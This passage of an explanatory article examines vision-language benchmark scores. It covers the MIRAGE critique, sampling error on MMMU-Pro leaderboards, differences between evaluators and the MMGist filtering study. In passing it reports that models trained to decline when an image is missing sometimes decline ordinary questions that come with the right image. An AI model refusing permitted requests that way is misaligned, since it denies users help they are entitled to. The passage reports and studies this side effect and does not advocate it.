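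They present this as a hypothesis and describe their evidence as correlational. The labels also can't show that a model ignored an image. A model may answer "pneumonia" from the text alone when it has no X-ray, then recognize pneumonia in the X-ray when it has one, and write much the same response both times.

### Can the models see?

The claim that models can't see has the least support. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026), six open models scored 40% to 69% on existing benchmark questions with the images and 5% to 9% without them. The strongest of the six, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 69.3% to 8.7%.

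To control how much the wording reveals about the answer, Singla and colleagues wrote four new questions about each of their 540 images. Some were harder versions of existing questions, and one was based only on the image. Open models' accuracy without images was between 1% and 9% on the new questions too. The questions based only on the image were the hardest for all eleven models, which scored between 10.0% and 42.0% on them. These questions also require several steps of reasoning, so their difficulty doesn't come only from vision. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the machine-written reference answers to these questions.

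The scores of 5% to 9% without images look low for questions from well-known benchmarks, since models can answer many such questions from the text alone. The models may have declined to answer, or the questions may have lacked the usual answer options. Singla and colleagues also didn't test the proprietary models without images, because of the cost. The scores therefore don't refute *MIRAGE*, but the open models couldn't have gained so much from the images without being able to see them.

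In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked separately that the answer to each question was in the image and not in an accompanying caption. Seven open models scored between 46% and 88% when given only the image and the question, and at chance (25%) when given only the caption and the question. The questions are fairly easy, because the researchers kept only those that a strong model could answer from the image. Adding the irrelevant caption to the image still led the models to change between 3.4% and 13.6% of their correct answers to wrong ones.

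### Responses to the study

The AI critic Gary Marcus drew a stronger conclusion from *MIRAGE* than Asadi and colleagues did. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, he took it as evidence that models don't understand what they see, and argued that jobs such as architect and film editor are probably safe from AI until researchers develop entirely new techniques. The scores on the cleaned MMMU-Pro count against such a broad reading.

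The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* noted that the researchers don't dispute that models can process images, but it also said the images contributed only the remaining 20 to 30% of performance. That assumes a model made no use of the image on any question it could answer from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues write that they do not claim models never use images or that all high scores are invalid. They haven't identified the internal mechanism, and they warn that B-Clean scores should be used only to compare the models involved in the cleaning. They recommend that researchers routinely test models without images, report the difference that images make, and use private or regularly updated questions.

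Other researchers have tried to train models to notice missing images. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to use images when the question nearly determines the answer. In training, a model's loss is lower when it gives the correct answer a higher probability. The most that using the image can reduce the average loss is

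I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is entropy, A the answer, Q the question and V the image. For the VQA questions that begin "Is there a clock", 98% of which have the answer "yes", the entropy given those words is only about 0.14 bits. Knowing the image can't reduce the average loss by more than that. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns what to do with one.

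Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained models to answer each question when given the right image and to decline when given a black image, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of another kind. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of unsupported answers to missing or wrong images fell from a range of 45.0% to 88.2% before training to a range of 2.9% to 18.1% after it. However, the trained models sometimes declined to answer even when they had the right image. In four runs of one model, they did so between 3.5% and 25.0% of the time.

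The training eliminated unsupported answers to black images. Most of the remaining errors involved mismatched images of the expected type, such as another patient's X-ray. These mismatches are harder to catch because nothing is obviously missing, and the model has to detect that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.

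## 2025 and 2026: what a leaderboard position means near the ceiling

When Asadi and colleagues cleaned MMMU-Pro, the two models that changed places were only about five questions apart. By September 2026, most neighbors at the top of the ordinary MMMU-Pro leaderboard were that close too. Vals AI, an independent testing company, had archived the test as saturated and stopped running it on new models. Its last table covers 93 models. The counts in the right-hand column follow from the percentages:

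| Rank | Model | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 1,730 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.64% | 1,568 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | 89.88% | 1,555 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.31% | 1,545 |
| 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.84% | 1,537 |
| 10 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 88.21% | 1,526 |
| 25 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.03% | 1,471 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, from spring 2025, scored 81.34%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.51% that November. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose by only about three points over the next ten months. Cheap models had also nearly caught up. GPT-5.6 Luna scored within four points of GPT-5.6 Sol at a twentieth of the input price.

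Artificial Analysis still runs the test. In November 2026, its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page listed GPT-6.2 Astra first with 89%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with a score that also rounds to 89%, and Gemini 4 Argon third with 88%.

### Sampling error

MMMU-Pro's questions are mostly a random draw from a larger pool, and a different draw would have given slightly different scores. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is

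√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 89%, the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11/1,730) = 0.0075, or about 0.75 percentage points. The 95% margin is twice that, so a score of 89% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 87.5% to 90.5%. About a dozen models in Vals' table scored within that range.

Published margins are easy to misread. Vals AI's *Gemini 3 Pro (11/25)* (2025) gives that model's score as 87.51% ± 0.80, which matches one standard error. A margin of one standard error misses the true value about a third of the time.

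The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because both scores vary. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.70² + 0.73²) = 1.0 points. Their scores are 0.76 points apart, so their order could easily be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are 2.43 points apart, which is 2.3 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in 50.

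That would be fairly convincing if someone had picked those two models in advance. But the top score out of 93 likely reflects some luck as well as ability, so Claude Fable 5.1's true accuracy is probably a little below 90.64%.

### Comparing two models question by question

The calculation above treats the two models as if they had answered different questions, but they answered the same ones. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't affect the gap between them. If one model alone is right on b questions and the other alone is right on c, the lead is b − c questions, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c).

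Claude Fable 5.1 missed 162 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 204. If they missed 120 of the same questions, Claude Fable 5.1 alone was right on 84 and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone on 42. The standard error of the 42-question lead would then be √126, or about 11 questions. The lead would be 3.7 standard errors instead of 2.3, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

This doesn't settle every ranking. Claude Opus 5 missed 175 questions. If the overlap were again 120 questions that both models missed, 55 would be missed only by Opus 5 and 42 only by Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 would lead by 13 questions with a standard error of about 10, so the order of the top two would remain uncertain.

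The overlap of 120 is invented, but models do tend to miss the same questions. Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and found 695 that no model ever answered correctly. If each model had missed 40% of the questions independently of the others, we would expect fewer than one question to be missed by all 12. Comparing models question by question should therefore narrow the uncertainty considerably, but it requires each model's answers as well as its total score.

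### One model, several scores

Sampling error does not explain why the same model's score differs by six or seven points between two websites. These are some of the figures that developers and Vals gave for the same models:

| Model | Developer's figure | Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 87.51% | 6.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 88.21% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 87.51% | 6.3 points |
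| GPT-5.5 | 81.2% | 88.27% | 7.1 points |

The Gemini figures in the second column come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), and the GPT figures from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

The scores probably differ mainly because the evaluators used different versions of the test. Vals describes the four-option version, while Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the official average of the ten-option and vision-only versions. OpenAI lists its own scores beside Google's 80.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that OpenAI also followed the official method.

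Fewer lucky guesses explain only a small part of the gap. Under the usual guessing model, a score of 88.21% with four options means that Gemini 3.1 Pro knew about 84.3% of the answers. With ten options, the same knowledge would give a score of about 86.3%. The other six points or so must come from more tempting added options, having to read screenshots, or differences in settings.

Google reports Gemini 3 Pro half a point ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Vals reports it 0.7 points behind. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, so the two results don't really conflict. Comparing scores from different sources is more misleading. On Vals' version of the test, GPT-5.5 scored five points higher than Claude Sonnet 5. Comparing OpenAI's reported 81.2% for GPT-5.5 with Vals' 83.01% for Sonnet 5 makes GPT-5.5 look worse.

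Artificial Analysis uses a third arrangement, the ten-option version alone. GPT-6.2 Astra came out after Vals had stopped testing, so its Vals score can only be estimated. If it scored 89% with ten options, it would score about 90.5% with four, even if the extra options only made guessing harder. That is practically level with Claude Fable 5.1.

These differences also affect the results in *MIRAGE*, which describes a four-option test and gives Gemini 3 Pro 81.0% with the images. That score matches Google's figure for the official version and is well below Vals' figure for four options, which supports the suspicion that the scores with images came from the harder versions. For GPT-5.1, replacing the study's 76.0% with Vals' 83.18% would lower the mirage score on MMMU-Pro from 63% to 58%.

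### Answer extraction, token limits and effort

Evaluators also differ in how they run and grade the same version. Vals and Artificial Analysis both use search patterns to find the letter the model chose. Vals asks the model to end with a line in the form "Answer: B" and adapted its pattern to allow for formatting symbols. Artificial Analysis looks for the same kind of line first, then tries eight looser patterns, and always takes the last match in case the model revised its answer. The looser patterns recover more answers but might also pick up a stray letter.

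Limits on response length can matter more. According to its benchmark page, Vals allows 8,192 output tokens (words or pieces of words) by default and 16,384 for models that reason at length. Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow. A model that runs out of tokens before giving its answer usually gets no credit. If a limit cuts off 3% of a model's responses and the model would have got 80% of those questions right, it loses 2.4 points, which is the gap between first and tenth place.

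It isn't always clear which settings produced a score. Vals' page for Gemini 3 Pro lists a limit of 65,536 tokens and a temperature of 1, but the benchmark page gives a temperature of 0 for all models. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.

Many models also have adjustable reasoning effort. Yuan and colleagues ran five models at low, medium and high effort on the questions that survived their filters. On those from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, average accuracy rose from 53.9% at low effort to 57.9% at medium and 60.1% at high. On visual perception questions, it rose by only 1.5 points from low to high. The effect is probably smaller on the full MMMU-Pro, where strong models get most questions right at any setting. Still, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at "Max" effort and the two Gemini 4 models at "Medium", so their scores are not for the same setting.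 Access to tools can also affect scores. OpenAI reports 83.2% for GPT-5.5 with tools, two points more than without them.

Some entries near the bottom of Vals' table look like faults in testing or scoring:

| Model | Accuracy | Related model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 22.77% | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 81.91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.07% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.31% |
| Grok 4.5 | 61.79% | Grok 4.3 | 83.06% |

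Qwen 3.5 Plus scored slightly below the 24.9% expected from random guessing, which is hard to believe because closely related models scored over 80%. Cut-off responses, failed requests or an unusual answer format could produce such a score. Grok 4.5 took almost 12 minutes per question on average, the longest in the table, so some of its requests may have timed out.

Claude Haiku 4.5's case is less clear, because it also did fairly badly in Yuan and colleagues' tests. It scored 8.5 points below GPT-5 Mini on their unfiltered questions and 33 points below it on Vals' version of MMMU-Pro, so a fault may have added to a real weakness.

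None of these faults has been confirmed. A fault that lowered a model's score by 20 points would be easy to notice, but one that lowered it by two would look like an ordinary result and could move the model from second place to tenth or lower.

### "Above human experts"

Vals' claim that the leading models have passed the best human experts relies on the original MMMU's human range, which ends at 88.6%. Yue, Zheng and colleagues give estimates for MMMU-Pro itself:

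| Version | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 75.4% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| Ten options or vision-only | 73.0% | 80.8% | 85.4% |

The highest estimate for the four-option version is also 88.6%, so using the older range doesn't change Vals' conclusion. Six models in its table score above that figure.

To make these estimates, Yue, Zheng and colleagues took the 577 MMMU-Pro questions that the students had already answered as part of MMMU. They kept an answer as it was if the student had written out a solution, and otherwise treated it as a possible guess. The top group had answered 511 of the 577 questions correctly (88.6%), 491 with a written solution and 20 without. Another 25 answers without a solution were wrong. For the ten-option version, the researchers counted two of these 45 unexplained answers as correct, giving 493 out of 577, or 85.4%.

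That tends to make the estimate too low, since blind guessing among ten options would get four or five of the 45 right. But the method also tends to make it too high, by assuming that no student with a written solution would have chosen one of the new options and that reading the question from a screenshot would have lowered nobody's score. The true human score could therefore be higher or lower than the estimate.

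Whether a model scores "above human experts" can also depend on the version of the test. GPT-5.5 scored 88.27% on Vals' four-option version, just below the high estimate for human experts. OpenAI reported 81.2% for the same model, just above the medium estimate for the version it used. GPT-6.2 Astra's 89% with ten options is more than three points above that version's high estimate, which supports a claim of beating human experts better than Vals' own comparison does. However, that estimate is based on college seniors, not practicing experts.

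The students' results also raise doubts about some of the questions. In biology, the top scorer got only 14 of the 20 shared questions right, even with textbooks to consult. The other six may have been hard, or their reference answers may have been wrong.

### Wrong reference answers

On a test with faulty reference answers, even a perfect model will usually score below 100%. If 5% of MMMU-Pro's reference answers were wrong, about 87 questions would be affected, more than half the number that Claude Fable 5.1 missed. A model could then overtake another by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers.

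The true number of faulty questions is uncertain. DatologyAI discarded 24.3% of MMMU-Pro as faulty, but Claude Fable 5.1 missed only 9.4% of the test. If both used the same questions, the model must have given the reference answer to discarded questions making up at least 14.9% of the test. Either many of those questions were sound, or the model matched the reference answer to many faulty ones, which would be a reason to suspect contamination.

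Yuan and colleagues checked for faults more cautiously. They counted three kinds: wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions, and scoring programs that might not recognize a correct answer. Five rules flagged suspicious questions, such as those where most responses gave the same "wrong" answer. Five models then judged each flagged question, received each other's verdicts, and judged it again. If at least three still found a fault, human reviewers examined the question and made the final decision.

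Of the 695 questions that all 12 models missed, 27.8% were found to be defective. The rest had no confirmed fault, so deleting every question that no model can answer would remove more sound questions than faulty ones.

### MMGist

This check was the last of three filters that Yuan and colleagues used to build MMGist, published in June 2026. They started from 23,250 questions in 18 benchmarks, including MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVista, BLINK and ZeroBench.

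| Filter | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Five models averaged above 50% without the image (80% for yes/no questions) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Twelve models averaged above 90% with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Human reviewers confirmed a fault | 1,569 | 7,262 |

The first filter removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the pool, for being answerable from text. The second filter would have removed more if it had run first, because the 12 models averaged above 90% on about 11,550 of the original questions, or 49.7%. Only 4,954 of these were left when it ran, so the first filter had already removed about 6,600. This means about 70% of the questions removed by the first filter were also very easy for models that had the image. As with B-Clean, removing them lowers scores even for models that used the pictures.

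The filters kept 15.7% of MMMU and 96.0% of ZeroBench, but these percentages don't measure the quality of the benchmarks. A question that every model now answers correctly may still be a sound test of vision. The filters kept nearly all of ZeroBench largely because its creators had chosen questions that strong models failed.

Across 27 models, the average score fell from 62.0% to 41.7%. It fell most on questions from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, from 72.9% to 40.3%. On visual logic puzzles, it fell only from 31.1% to 22.5%.

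Yuan and colleagues also report that MMGist improves "cross-model discrimination" by 78%. Their measure is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by the average score, so it can rise just because the average falls. The spread of scores grew by only about a fifth, with the gap between the top five and bottom five models, for example, going from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

A wider gap in percentage points isn't always stronger evidence. If someone deleted 1,000 MMMU-Pro questions that both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly, the gap between them would grow from about 0.75 to 1.8 percentage points, but the difference would still be 13 questions. Deleting easy questions makes a test cheaper to run, but researchers need more questions on which the models differ to tell close models apart.

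### Inflated scores and sound rankings

Although scores fell by 20 points, the order of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is how many places each one moved. With 27 models and squared moves that add up to 50, this gives 1 − 300/19,656, or 0.98. The top four models kept their places, and 21 of the 27 moved by one place at most.

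Inflated scores can still rank models well if the inflation is similar for all of them, or if the models that are best at using images are also best at answering without them. Suppose half of a test's questions can be answered from text. Model A scores 60% on the questions that need an image and 90% on the rest, and model B scores 50% and 85%. Their overall scores, 75% and 67.5%, overstate how well they use images but still correctly rank A above B. The two abilities plausibly go together in general-purpose models, since developers with more data and computing power can use them to improve both vision and knowledge.

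The ranking becomes unreliable when one model benefits from the shortcut more than the others. Suppose model C would normally score 40% on the image questions and 80% on the rest, for 60% overall. If its training data contained the answers to the text-only half, it might score 98% there and 69% overall, and would pass B without using images any better. The small text-only model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions is an extreme example. A ranking of general-purpose models therefore gives little reason to trust the position of a model trained for one benchmark.

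A correlation across 27 very different models also says little about close ones. On the unfiltered questions, the best model scored 77.3% and the worst 39.7%, and no reasonable filter would reverse that order. The two results are not independent either, because every MMGist question was also in the original pool. Closely matched models give a better idea of what could happen near the top of a leaderboard. These four started within half a point of each other:

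| Model | Unfiltered score and rank | MMGist score and rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% (5th) | 49.8% (8th) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.6% (6th) | 54.1% (5th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 69.6% (7th) | 50.6% (7th) |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 69.6% (8th) | 51.3% (6th) |

GPT-5 went from first of the four to last. The rank correlation among the four is −0.4, although four models are too few for that number to mean much. The top ten models in Vals' table are within 2.5 points of each other, so their order could be similarly fragile.

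Even a stable overall ranking can hide large differences between abilities. On the MMGist questions from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, GPT-5 scored 60.9% and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 32.7%. On spatial questions, which include counting objects, the small model led GPT-5 by 73.5% to 63.6%.
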